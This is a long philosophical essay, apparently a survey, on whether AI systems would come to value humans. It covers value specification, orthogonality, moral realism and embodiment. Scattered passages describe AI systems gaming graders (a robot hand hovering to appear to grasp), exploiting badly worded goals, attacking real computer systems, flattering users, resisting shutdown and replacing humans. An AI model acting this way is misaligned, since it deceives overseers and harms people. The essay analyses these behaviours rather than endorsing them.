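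Wentworth describes an AI that tries to learn what someone wants by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. In one of these worlds, a genocide is under way but doesn't appear in the pictures, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. When mass graves appear, usually in pictures of news broadcasts, the person ranks the world low. The AI may conclude that people want mass killings to stay out of the news.

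People want others to be happy, even when they will never know the outcome. Someone can care about strangers their choices will never affect, so a record of those choices would not show that they care. Some of the things people value may not exist. A person who wants ghosts to be happy has a real preference, but it is unclear what an AI should do about it.

If the AI adopts the human's model of the world, it also adopts that model's mistakes and gaps. Premodern people had no concept of genetic engineering, for example, so asking them to approve or reject it would not have been very informative. But if the AI uses its own model, that model may not include the things the human cares about. The pointers problem is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model of it.

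Lang and Forré (2025) propose a partial solution in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They cite an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The people grading it from video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only hovering in front of the ball, so the system got good marks for hovering. If the system had a model of what the graders believed, it could assign the good marks to grasping, the behaviour they thought they had seen.

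In their model, an outcome's value is the sum of its features, each multiplied by what it is worth to the person. The person's feedback is the same sum, calculated from the features the person believes are present. If those beliefs vary enough, the system can infer the person's values from the feedback; otherwise, some values remain ambiguous. Someone who believed every smiling person was happy would never give feedback that distinguished smiles from happiness, and a system that learned from this person might count smiles as success even without happiness. Lang and Forré's work is theoretical, and they leave tests on real systems for later.

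There is some reason to think that human and machine concepts often match anyway. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two agents that make the same predictions about what they observe. It proves that one agent can be sure its concept can be worked out from the other's if and only if two conditions hold. Separate parts of the observations must be independent of each other given the concept, and each part alone must be enough to determine the concept. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, because a thermometer gives the same reading anywhere in the gas, and once you know the temperature, the details of one region tell you nothing about a distant one.

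### Who counts as human

For an ordinary adult, "human" comes close to meeting the condition that each part alone should be enough to identify one, because a voice, a face or a drop of blood will each show that somebody is human. Biology already separates these clues in an embryo, which has human DNA but no voice. Future technology could separate them too. A computer simulation of someone's brain, often called an uploaded mind, might talk exactly as that person did but have no cells. A person with heavily edited genes could be like anyone else in conversation but not in a laboratory test.

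When the clues conflict, two agents that agree about every ordinary person may classify the same case differently without either making a mistake that more data would correct. People disagree about embryos, so an AI that had read everything written about them would find no settled answer. De Blanc's method would assign a number to the uploaded mind, as it did to the middle square, but the number would reflect how well the upload fits an old predictive model. It would not reflect whether the upload can suffer unless the old model happened to include that.

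Strong optimisation makes borderline cases more important, because the optimiser searches for the easiest way to satisfy the definition. If the goal is to have as many healthy humans as possible, and a human is defined as anything alive with human DNA, then dishes of cultured cells satisfy the goal very well. A definition that requires fluent conversation includes chatbots but excludes newborn babies. If smiling faces are the measure of happiness, photographs of them count too. A definition that works for every case its author has seen can still fail in this way, since the optimiser can score higher by creating cases the author never saw.

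### What language models changed

Much of this work assumed that someone would have to write out human values for a machine that started with no knowledge of them. In Yudkowsky's best-known illustration, a child asks a genie to move their mother farther from the centre of a burning building, and the genie throws her out of it. To make the wish safe, the child would have to specify that she must be alive, unburned, and everything else a person would consider in judging the result. Soares used the example of Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which fills a cauldron as instructed and floods the room.

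LLMs rarely misunderstand people this badly. They learn a concept of humans from human text, along with much tacit knowledge of what people mind, including many things no designer would think to list. A current model asked to plan the river would very probably mention the town's drinking water.

Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), argued that GPT-4's answers to ethical questions should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He said they had thought it would be hard to produce a function that people can inspect and use to tell good outcomes from bad ones, not that they had thought AI would be unable to understand human values. A system that merely understands values might lie about them or not reveal them, but OpenAI's GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions when asked and usually did what people meant. Barnett concluded that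 developers would soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome was good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's, though he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about the answer.

### Knowing what people want and acting on it

Yudkowsky replied under Barnett's post that a superintelligence could obviously predict what humans approve of, and that he had never thought otherwise. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because developers have to get those values into the AI's preferences, which is much harder than getting them into its predictions. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if anyone knew how to build the rest of the machine.

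MIRI's technical agenda, which Barnett quotes, makes the same point with contraception. People have learned that evolution made sex pleasurable because it leads to children, but they haven't adopted evolution's "goal" or come to feel that contraceptives are wrong. An AI could likewise understand exactly what its developers were hoping for and have no reason to pursue it.

Another commenter raised the possibility of a very short program that asks GPT what is good and does it. Someone replied that a program could just as easily call a random phone number and ask whoever answered, and that nobody would call this a solution to alignment. Others thought the comparison was unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, while a language model can be part of the system making the decision and use everything that system knows.

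Another reply in the same discussion is that a model's better understanding helps only if it makes the desired goal simpler relative to its rivals. Suppose that training tends to find the simplest goal that earns a good score, and that specifying "what people value" using a weak model's knowledge takes 40 bits, while a rival goal with the same score takes 30. If every extra bit halves a goal's chances, the rival is 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times as likely. A more knowledgeable model might reduce the figures to 20 and 10, which makes human values much easier to specify but leaves the odds against them at about 1,000 to 1.

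Nobody has measured these quantities in a real network, and the odds could favour human values. Developers also have some control, because they can add training examples on which a rival goal would score badly. One critic in the discussion asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't hold them, and what evidence would settle this. That is a fair challenge to confident claims on either side. Knowing what humans value is different from caring about it, but this doesn't show that any particular model doesn't care.

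### The specification problem in 2026

Recent tests suggest that models also fail to use what they know for less dramatic reasons. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 simulated phone tasks, each with requirements the user hadn't stated. One user wants to share a colleague's earbuds for a podcast, so the agent also has to switch to mono sound and centre the balance, or one listener will miss half of it. Another asks the agent to delete old documents to free up space, but would be upset to lose any that have no backup.

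The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the tasks. That rate doesn't represent everyday use, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed. The labs have also released stronger models since. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly successful attempts in which the agent could have found out what it needed to know. Agents often acted without looking around first, or changed a setting without checking whether the change should be temporary. A model with plenty of common sense can still leave something out if nothing prompts it to check.

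Developers also can't rely on a model's description of its own values to predict its choices. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading LLMs a standard questionnaire about values and 3,000 situations based on requests for advice on Reddit. The correlation between the values the models reported and those they acted on was only 0.3. The 55 people in the study showed a similar gap, with a correlation of 0.4.

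Using an LLM's judgement as the objective, as Barnett suggests, also brings back the problem of strong optimisation. Suppose a model judges plans almost perfectly, but one plan in a million is terrible and still gets top marks. A planner that proposes a single plan will almost never encounter the error. If it searches ten million plans and picks the highest-rated, it will almost certainly encounter about ten such plans and may well choose one. A model that judges as well as an ordinary person is therefore adequate for ordinary requests, but much less so for a system that searches far more widely than people do. People can reduce the risk by checking the chosen plan or limiting the search.

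Barnett was right that LLMs have made it much easier to describe what people value. No one now needs to list everything a river planner should protect. But training still relies on proxies such as test results and human approval, and a system can score well on these without valuing people for their own sake. The harder task in 2026 is to make a system act on what it knows about human values, even when a shortcut would earn it a higher score. Some philosophers would say that a sufficiently intelligent system would do this on its own, because understanding what matters to people would give it a reason to care.

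## Whether intelligence alone would lead to concern for humans

The orthogonality thesis is the usual reason for doubting that a very intelligent system would come to care about people simply by working out that it should. If a system would do this, developers would only have to make it intelligent enough, and would not have to get human values into its goals.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

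Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", meaning that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. An extremely intelligent agent might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple agent could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

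Much of the thesis's appeal comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without a desire. Suppose someone wants gin and learns that the glass in front of them contains petrol. They stop wanting to drink from it, but only because they wanted gin. If all learning affects desires in this way, an AI that wants only to count sand can learn everything there is to know and never come to want anything else for its own sake.

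Bostrom's version would hold even if Hume were wrong and the belief that killing is wrong could deter an agent without help from any desire. An intelligent agent might still have a desire strong enough to outweigh that belief, or might never form it. Its design might even be so unlike a human mind that it pursues a goal without having anything we would call beliefs or desires.

Bostrom also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be excellent at planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. This narrow definition makes his thesis easier to defend, but some of his critics object to the definition.

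### From possible to likely

The thesis is about which agents could exist, so a brilliant sand-counter may be possible without being likely. It contradicts the view that intelligence guarantees concern for people, but it leaves open how often the two will go together. Bostrom suggests that we could predict a system's goals from what its designers want and are able to build. If the system were a detailed copy of a human brain, we could also predict its goals from the motives of the person copied.

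People who think indifference is likely, not just possible, often start from a general distrust that Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, calls deep atheism and finds above all in Yudkowsky. An ordinary atheist doesn't expect God to look after us, and a deep atheist doesn't expect nature or intelligence to do so either. Carlsmith explains the reasoning with a box of sand. If you shake the box, you probably won't get a sandcastle, because sandcastles are a tiny fraction of the ways sand can be arranged. If good goals are as rare among possible goals, an agent about which we know nothing else probably doesn't have one. Evil goals are also rare, so the agent is most likely indifferent.

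Carlsmith admits that this argument is far from rigorous. It depends on what counts as good, since someone who wanted only an absence of suffering would be satisfied with almost any arrangement of sand. Evidence can also quickly override such a starting assumption. For example, Carlsmith has a car, even though most arrangements of atoms aren't cars. What we know about training should count for more than the proportion of good goals among all possible ones, because developers don't pick an AI's goals at random.

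### An argument in four premises

To show that intelligence would bring concern for humans, it isn't enough to show that intelligent agents can think about ethics. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) lists three assumptions that the idea needs, and Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, divides up much the same ground. Put together, they give an argument with four premises:

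1. There are moral truths that give every agent reasons to act, whatever it happens to want.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would discover these truths.
3. Discovering them would move it to act on them.
4. Acting on them would mean protecting humans.

Someone who gave each of the four premises a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would have to give the conclusion only a 24% chance. To be 90% confident of the conclusion, they would need to be more than 97% confident at each step.

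### Moral truths that apply to every agent

Moral realists think moral claims can be true regardless of how anyone feels about them. They say torturing a child for fun would still be wrong if everybody came to enjoy it. Changes in moral opinion can also look like discoveries. The philosopher Peter Singer describes how people have extended their concern from family and tribe to other nations and races, and few now think this was merely a change of taste. Carlsmith, who is critical of realism, says his deepest moral experiences feel more like perceiving something than inventing it.

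Moral disagreement counts against moral realism, though not decisively, because people also disagree about matters of fact. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* gives the example of Westerners who think arranged marriages are unethical and Indians who are shocked that Westerners put their parents in retirement homes.

It is harder to explain how a moral truth could give an agent with other goals a reason to act on it. Häggström takes an example from Müller and Cannon's *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), in which a superintelligent program whose goal is to win at the board game Go considers the claim that killing all humans has negative utility. If "utility" means the program's own, the claim is false, because the deaths alone don't make it lose any games. If it means the world's total of pleasure minus suffering, the program can accept the claim and kill everyone anyway,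 because raising that total is not its goal. A moral realist needs some other meaning that makes the claim true and gives the program a reason not to kill.

Philosophers disagree about whether there is an objective morality. Müller and Cannon suggest that people who deny it can't discuss whose ethics is better. Häggström, who is highly sceptical of moral realism, calls this a straw man and says he discusses such questions almost daily.

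### Whether an intelligent agent would find them

The case for the second premise is that someone who reasons and learns better in general should also reason and learn better about morality. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, repeats Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception.

The scientists who left Nazi Germany are weak evidence that intelligence leads to decency. Many of them were Jewish and had lost their posts, so they didn't need exceptional minds to see what was wrong with the regime. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, were enthusiastic Nazis. All these people also had human feelings to reason from, so even if intelligence and decency were strongly linked among them, we could infer little about a system that had no such feelings.

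Moral realists also face a puzzle about how anyone could find the moral truths they describe. Carlsmith considers the view that these truths lie outside nature and have no effect on it. Our moral intuitions, which nature produced, would then match the truths only by luck, and a more intelligent agent would be no better able to find them than we are. If the truths do affect thinking beings through reason, we should expect aliens and AI systems to come to agree with us about morality, as they would about arithmetic.

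Current LLMs largely agree with humans about ethics, but they learned from human writing, so their agreement doesn't show whether intelligence alone would lead to concern for humans. AlphaGo Zero is a better comparison because it learned Go without seeing any human play and still rediscovered standard sequences that players had worked out over centuries. Nobody has built a system that arrived at human ethics without learning from humans.

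In a 2015 Oxford University Press blog post, *What might superintelligences value?*, the philosopher Tim Mulgan suggests another way for agents with different aims to converge. Knowledge helps with any goal, so every rational agent will try to understand the universe. An agent might then discover a God or a cosmic purpose, which might change what it wants. Mulgan points out that we can't rule this out until we understand the universe ourselves, but that is little reason to rely on it.

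### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon argue that the usual case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first claim is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Its second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both claims, but think the first concerns general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, while the second concerns only the ability to find efficient means to a given goal. If so, the two claims don't combine into a valid argument.

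Müller and Cannon's Go program shows why this is hard to repair. A program that considers only the board is harmless. To become dangerous, it has to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think so far beyond the game could not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

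Häggström agrees that the program could have all these thoughts. But an agent considering a new final goal can only compare it with the old one by the standard of the goal it already has. Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips expects to make a billion of them if it keeps that goal, and a thousand if it switches to preserving ecosystems. By its current goal, switching would be a mistake. Dung makes the same point about a footballer who wants their team to win. Changing that wish would be bad for the team, since the player might then join the other side. Müller and Cannon's general fits this pattern too, because she gives up the battle to help win the war, which is still her goal.

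An agent might still have reasons of its own to change its final goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the captive adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, it offers to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The captive accepts, because the deal brings it more paperclips.

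None of this would persuade a moral internalist, who holds that nobody can know an act is right without having some motive to do it. Häggström concedes that his argument is slightly circular here. It assumes that an agent can have a final goal that moral knowledge won't change, which the internalist denies. The internalist can point out that we doubt the sincerity of someone who calls cruelty wrong but feels no reluctance to be cruel. But many people agree that they ought to give more to charity and don't. Even if moral knowledge always brings some motive, that motive could be weaker than the desire for paperclips.

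Moral realists can fall back on the view that an AI would know the moral truth without being moved by it. As Carlsmith says, this loses most of the reassurance that realism seemed to offer. It is also close to Yudkowsky's view that a superintelligence would know perfectly well what humans mean by "good".

Müller and Cannon are right that an AI capable of taking over would be capable of questioning its goals. But the orthogonality thesis is compatible with that ability, so their argument does not show that the two claims conflict. Häggström's reply works best for an agent with one definite final goal, and nobody writes such a goal into an LLM. A system with vague or conflicting goals has to settle them somehow, and might change them a good deal in the process.

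### Goals that an agent has to work out

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that almost any goal worth giving a machine will be vague. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, or clips that nobody could use because the machine has turned all the paper and people into clips. Because designers can't answer every such question in advance, the machine will have to learn what its goal is.

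But learning a final goal seems impossible, because any standard for judging whether the agent has learned it correctly would be the real final goal. Petersen proposes that the agent instead seek coherence, adjusting its beliefs and aims until they fit together and treating none of them as beyond revision. He thinks people do something similar. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, we think both that his basic values have changed and that he is better for it.

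Petersen then argues that coherence leads to cooperation. A coherent agent has to make plans that its future selves will carry out. For software that can copy and divide itself, no sharp line separates a future self from a descendant, so a shared goal connects them. Petersen extends this connection backwards to the human designers. The machine can work out that they wanted paperclips for holding paper together, and will interpret its goal accordingly. It will find no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's either, so it will try to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen considers roughly what ethical reasoning is.

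This argument is attractive because it does not depend on moral truths that exist independently of what anyone wants. It is least convincing when applied to predecessors. An agent has good reason to care what its successors want, because they will act on its goal, but it has no similar reason to adopt its predecessors' aims. For example, someone who inherits a tobacco company may understand exactly what their grandfather hoped for and still close it down.

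Petersen also acknowledges that a perfectly coherent agent might be a Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. His argument might not apply to a machine with a goal simple enough to specify exactly, such as making clips of one alloy and size. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%.

### Whether morality would favour humans

If an AI did discover the moral truth and act on it, there is some reason to expect that people would be safe. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* reports that every culture recognises that hurting others for no reason is wrong. Killing billions of people who want to live would need an extraordinary justification.

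Some moral theories might give an AI a reason to replace humans. Classical utilitarians want the greatest possible total of pleasure minus suffering. A human body runs on about 100 watts. If a digital mind could enjoy its life just as much on one watt, a utilitarian AI with a fixed supply of energy could increase the total by replacing each person with a hundred such minds. This AI would still count human happiness at full value, so it would value humans by the definition used earlier.

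Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes an extreme case, "hedonium", which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible per kilogram. Human brains would fall far short of that, so an AI following a utilitarianism that maximises pleasure would convert them into hedonium along with everything else. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which hedonium gets nearly all of the accessible universe and we keep the Milky Way. Häggström concludes from the example that if this kind of utilitarianism is true and intelligence leads to moral action, building a superintelligence would doom us. We would be safer if intelligence did not make machines moral, because then we might be able to give them values of our own choosing.

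Other moral theories give humans more protection. If people have a right not to be killed, it would be wrong for an AI to kill them to make room for happier minds. If morality is about benefiting those who exist, never creating a billion digital minds is no loss. Yet even under these theories, humans might not matter most. People commonly rank themselves above ants because human lives are richer, and by that standard some AI systems might rank above people. An AI that gave chickens more weight than we do might also close every poultry farm in the world, leaving the farmers unharmed but without a say in the decision.

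Müller and Cannon go further and say there are some arguments for regarding human extinction as the ethically best outcome, though it might not involve harming anyone. In that case, they think, it would be odd to call it a risk. Dung likewise says that if extinction were morally best, humans arguably should not resist it. But this changes the question from whether an advanced AI would look after people to whether it should. Someone worried that it wouldn't will not be reassured that it had an excellent reason.

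Mulgan thinks it "illicitly anthropocentric" to assume that the right values would be friendly to us, since superintelligences might discover a God to whom humans are irrelevant. He adds that trying to build a friendly AI could backfire. To look after people reliably, he argues, an AI would have to understand first-hand what it is like to have goals and experiences, which would make it a fully rational agent. If all such agents converge on the same values, and those values leave humans out, the friendly AI would eventually disregard us, whereas a machine with a narrower mind might have left us alone. This argument depends on the doubtful claim that an AI without first-hand understanding could not help people reliably.

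A realist would find it hard to reject Mulgan's more general point that if morality doesn't depend on what humans want, we can't assume it will suit us. Even if the arguments for the first three premises all succeed, they don't support the fourth.

Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea of treating an agent's changing goal as a path. Such a path can end at nearly any goal if the orthogonality thesis is right, but at only one if all of realism's assumptions hold. There could also be several endpoints, in which case developers would need to start a system close enough to an acceptable one that its own reflection would take it there.

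### Models that learn values from human text

LLMs start much closer to human values than an AI built only to count grains of sand would. Heylighen argued in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026) that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to LLMs, because they learn knowledge and values together. Most writers want their readers' approval, so they condemn murder when they mention it. A model that has learned to continue such texts will complete "Killing innocent people is" with words like "morally wrong", and almost never with "OK". Heylighen thinks the same holds for plans. An LLM designing a paperclip factory would not propose human flesh as a raw material, even if it knew how to use it, because nothing it has read would make that a plausible next step.

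He supports this with the more general claim that an intelligence without values would be paralysed, because no agent can examine every possible action and it needs values to pick out what is relevant. This seems right, but the values needn't be kind ones. A burglar, for example, also has to know which details of a house matter. The argument shows that an intelligent agent must care about something, which is consistent with Bostrom's thesis.

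Heylighen's account of LLMs describes one way to produce an intelligent system with roughly human values. Bostrom anticipated something similar when he said that a copied brain might keep its owner's motives. To refute the thesis, Heylighen would have to show that nobody could build an equally intelligent system with different values. He accepts that a misguided company might force an LLM to maximise a single quantity, and predicts that this would make the LLM less creative and less intelligent. Perhaps it would, but experiments would be needed to establish by how much.

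LLMs also provide some evidence on the other side. Crime novels and court reports are full of criminal plans, though Heylighen calls it highly unlikely that LLMs' training texts include such plans. A model that can continue a detective story has to predict what both the poisoner and the detective will do next. It uses the same stored knowledge for both, and the prompt largely determines whose values guide the result. This is a small-scale example of intelligence and goals varying separately. Later training can move a model further from the average writer, particularly when it rewards results such as passing a test.

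Heylighen's argument is much better as an argument about what is likely. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws on work by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini to make a related case that LLMs are much less prone than simpler systems to exploit a badly worded goal, because they understand morality well. In one well-known failure, an agent learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened, and any current LLM could explain why that is a mistake. The paper adds that no existing example of a system learning the wrong goal comes close to what a catastrophe would require.

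However, explaining a mistake is easier than avoiding it. Claude Mythos 5, for example, attacked computer systems that it was capable of recognising as real. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) points out that LLMs are far more capable than they were three years ago, yet they have continued to flatter users and use tools unsafely from one generation to the next. These faults may have become rarer, but greater capability has not removed them.

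If LLMs turn out to value people, it will be largely because of the human writing and human judgements that shaped them. That could suit us better than if they discovered moral truth, since human writers tend to favour humans. Carlsmith notes that even a deep atheist, who assumes nothing in advance, may come to trust a parent, an institution or a natural process after seeing how it behaves. The same should be true of a model, provided that it is tested in the situations where its values would matter most.

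Heylighen doubts that LLMs have values in the full sense. He calls what they have "acquired preferences" because, unlike living things, they have no drive to sustain themselves. On his view, a model could reproduce every human moral judgement without anything mattering to it.

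## Whether caring requires a body or drives

Heylighen's doubt about LLMs belongs to an older line of thought, which holds that only living things can care. On this view, caring about something means having a stake in what happens to it, and only a system that has to work to stay in existence has a stake in anything. AI systems don't have to do that work, so they don't care about anything, including humans.

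We can call this the argument from life. It is the fullest case for incapacity, the view that no AI can care about anything. If it succeeds, it applies to every AI system that isn't alive, however intelligent it is and however carefully its developers choose its goals.

### Having something at stake

The philosopher John Haugeland wrote the best-known line on the subject in a 1979 essay about whether computers could understand ordinary language: "the problem with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn" (quoted in the 2026 blog post *AI's Indifferent Intelligence*).

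*The Prospects for AI*, a set of course notes from Lancaster University, retells a story Haugeland used to make a point about comprehension. A woman's tame rat took fright at a dog and ran up the leg of her jeans. Any movement might have crushed it, so she sheepishly let the jeans down and pulled it out, and passers-by applauded. German has several words for "sheepish", some of which suggest stupidity and others bashfulness. To choose the right one, a translator has to see that the woman was embarrassed. Haugeland thought that recognising her embarrassment required a sense of self that embarrassment could threaten.

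LLMs now routinely make choices of this kind, so translating the story well doesn't seem to require a self. In *Haugeland's understanding*, Lemelin (2025) defends Haugeland's view by treating care and the capacity to take responsibility as conditions of genuine understanding, so even a perfect translation would not prove that the translator had understood. This saves the view, but a lack of care might then make no difference to what a system can do.

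Hans Jonas, a philosopher of biology, argued that having something at stake originates in metabolism. A living thing is not identical with the matter it consists of, because that matter keeps passing through it. An animal soon dies if it stops taking in food and air, while a stone persists without doing anything. In one of the *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, written to his wife, Jonas describes how an organism meets the outside world in terms of an "overwhelming interest in its own life-process". The philosopher Alva Noë draws on Jonas in Aeon's *Can computers think?*, where he writes that something is always disturbing people, like a pebble in the shoe. Noë thinks there would be no goals, tasks or care without that kind of disturbance.

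It is less clear how Jonas could know that an organism has such an interest. *Naturalized Teleology* (2023) describes his dispute with cybernetics, the science of systems that seem to control themselves. Jonas held that cybernetics had failed to explain purpose, and that we know purpose is real from experience rather than from scientific explanation. Anyone who has been short of breath, for example, knows what it is to need air. But we have no experience of being a bacterium or a computer, so experience is a poor guide to which things have purposes.

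### Self-production and purpose

The usual vocabulary for describing what living things have in common comes from the Chilean biologists Maturana and Varela. *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980) defines an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produces the components that keep the network going and set it apart as a unit. In a cell, for example, chemical reactions build the membrane, and the membrane holds the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. A car is not autopoietic, because its parts come from factories and driving it doesn't produce more parts. Maturana and Varela call a system allopoietic if it produces something other than itself.

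Their definition doesn't mention carbon or cells. They regard living things as machines, and hold that any physical system with this organisation would be alive. They also dismiss as nonsense the fear that life would lose its beauty if people could design it. Under their theory, present computers therefore aren't alive, but something else that people build could be.

A bigger difficulty for the argument from life is that Maturana and Varela don't think self-production gives a system any purposes. They devote a chapter, *Dispensability of Teleonomy*, to denying that purpose is part of how any machine, including a living one, is organised. In their view, someone who says that a bacterium is looking for sugar is describing how its movements fit into a wider context that the observer has chosen to consider.

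Later writers known as enactivists brought purpose back. One of them, the philosopher Evan Thompson, describes bacteria that tumble until they happen to face a higher concentration of sugar, and then swim forward. He argues that sucrose is food only because the bacterium's metabolism can use it, and that the metabolism therefore gives the bacterium's surroundings a meaning they don't have in purely physical terms.

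Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, use a candle flame to argue that a thing can depend on some parts of its surroundings and not on others without having a point of view on them. A flame needs a gas such as oxygen to keep burning, while nitrogen makes no difference to it. It even helps sustain itself, since its heat melts the wax and the rising gas draws in fresh air. Yet nobody thinks a flame values oxygen or seeks it out.

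An enactivist could reply that a bacterium, unlike a flame, detects when things are getting worse and changes what it is doing. That is a real difference, but a robot vacuum cleaner that heads for its charger when its battery runs low does much the same. If detecting and correcting a problem is enough, the vacuum cleaner already has a little at stake. If feeling is also necessary, enactivists still have to explain why only something that produces itself could feel.

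### What computers do not need

The philosopher Margaret Boden applied the argument to computers in *Robot says: Whatever*, a 2018 Aeon essay. It opens with John Marcher, a Henry James character who is helpful and considerate to a friend for years, although she never really matters to him. Boden compares him to AI systems, "for which nothing matters".

Taylor (2018), in *Three rules for any article on AI*, quotes Boden's essay at length and argues with it. Boden begins with the psychologist Abraham Maslow's list of human needs, which runs from food and safety up to love, respect and self-fulfilment. A man queuing for rye bread may be hungry, or he may want to impress a guest with cucumber sandwiches, put the loaf in a still life or test it for ergot poisoning. Boden thinks all such goals ultimately rest on the man's own needs, whereas a program's goals always lead back to someone else's goals.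 Garry Kasparov was devastated when IBM's Deep Blue beat him at chess in 1997, but the chess program Stockfish 8 felt no humiliation when AlphaZero trounced it twenty years later.

Boden goes further, arguing that it makes no sense to imagine future AI systems with needs, because only systems that exist autonomously have needs, and she equates these with living organisms. Taylor asks what is so special about silicon. If people are also machines of a sort, Boden should say which part of human motivation nobody could ever build. Taylor also distinguishes needing from wanting, since a program may need electricity without wanting it. The psychiatrist David Silbersweig raises a similar objection in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Robots won't take over the world because of their lack of emotions*. Given what is known about the mechanisms behind human experience, he thinks a non-human system might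 have a meaningful form of experience, though it is unclear to him how anyone would check. Equating autonomous systems with organisms answers neither objection, because it rules out needs in AI by definition.

Heylighen has a better answer, because he explains how values could have come from life. An organism survives only while energy and materials flow through it, and natural selection removed organisms that managed this flow badly. It also favoured organisms with internal checks that rule out a mistake before it becomes fatal. For instance, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such checks "vicarious selectors" because they stand in for natural selection. Pain, thirst and fear work the same way, and in Heylighen's account people's more abstract values grew out of these older checks.

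Present AI systems have no such history. Data centre staff maintain a model's power and cooling, and the model's decisions take no account of either. An LLM may write that a message has made it anxious, but its weights stay the same, and no trace of the reported anxiety remains once someone deletes the conversation. Heylighen calls such a system "allotelic", meaning that its goals come from someone else. He doubts that a robot body would change this, because a robot consists mostly of hard, inert material that needs nothing except recharging. He does not rule out feeling in something non-biological, but thinks that nobody can yet build a system as sensitive to its own condition as an organism is.

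This is the strongest part of the argument from life. One of Taylor's readers compared an AI program to an abacus on top of the Great Pyramid, with the pyramid standing for the factories, schools and power supplies that people keep running. A program could monitor its own servers, but at present it would do so because somebody had given it that job.

### Harmless or untrustworthy

People who accept that AI systems care about nothing disagree about whether this is good news. Boden thought it was. On whether robots would take over, she said that "they certainly won't want to" (*Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88*, The New York Times, 2025). Heylighen agrees, arguing that the urge to dominate comes from a long history of competition for food and mates, while AI systems compete to be useful, which makes them submissive. The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer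 scientist Yann LeCun have also argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that people who expect one are attributing the habits of social primates to machines. Harvey (2024), who works in the cybernetic tradition, writes that "the robots could not care less" and suggests that any risk may therefore be entirely the fault of human users.

Stewart's *The human biological advantage over AI* (2024) starts from nearly the same premises but reaches the opposite conclusion. He argues that people know murder is wrong because their nervous systems let them feel pain and loss. AI systems "have no skin in the game", so he thinks any ethics they developed would be unreliable. An AI might behave lovingly while that served its goals, then stop as soon as it calculated that something else would serve them better. Stewart compares such an AI to a psychopath, who is more dangerous because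 he imitates empathy well.

In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini would worry about a machine that had something at stake. He expects the nearer danger to come from digital systems that begin to act like organisms, using energy to maintain and reproduce themselves, and he thinks this could happen without high intelligence.

Boden and Stewart contradict each other less than they seem to. Boden is considering a machine that wants to rule people, while Stewart is considering one that has power and no reason to hold back. Both could be right about a system that has no wish to rule people and no objection to hurting them.

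Stewart's comparison also counts against his own conclusion. Psychopaths have nervous systems, feel pain and have to eat, so having a body at risk evidently doesn't guarantee concern for others. A disposition can also be reliable even if nobody feels it. A lorry driver's good intentions may weaken over a long shift, but the lorry's speed limiter, which has no feelings about pedestrians, works as well at the end as at the beginning.

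### A missile that feels nothing

Much of this dispute comes from using "care" to mean two different things. One is felt concern, which means experiencing how things turn out as mattering. The other is goal-directed behaviour, which means acting to bring about a particular result and adjusting when circumstances change. The two usually occur together in people, but they can occur separately.

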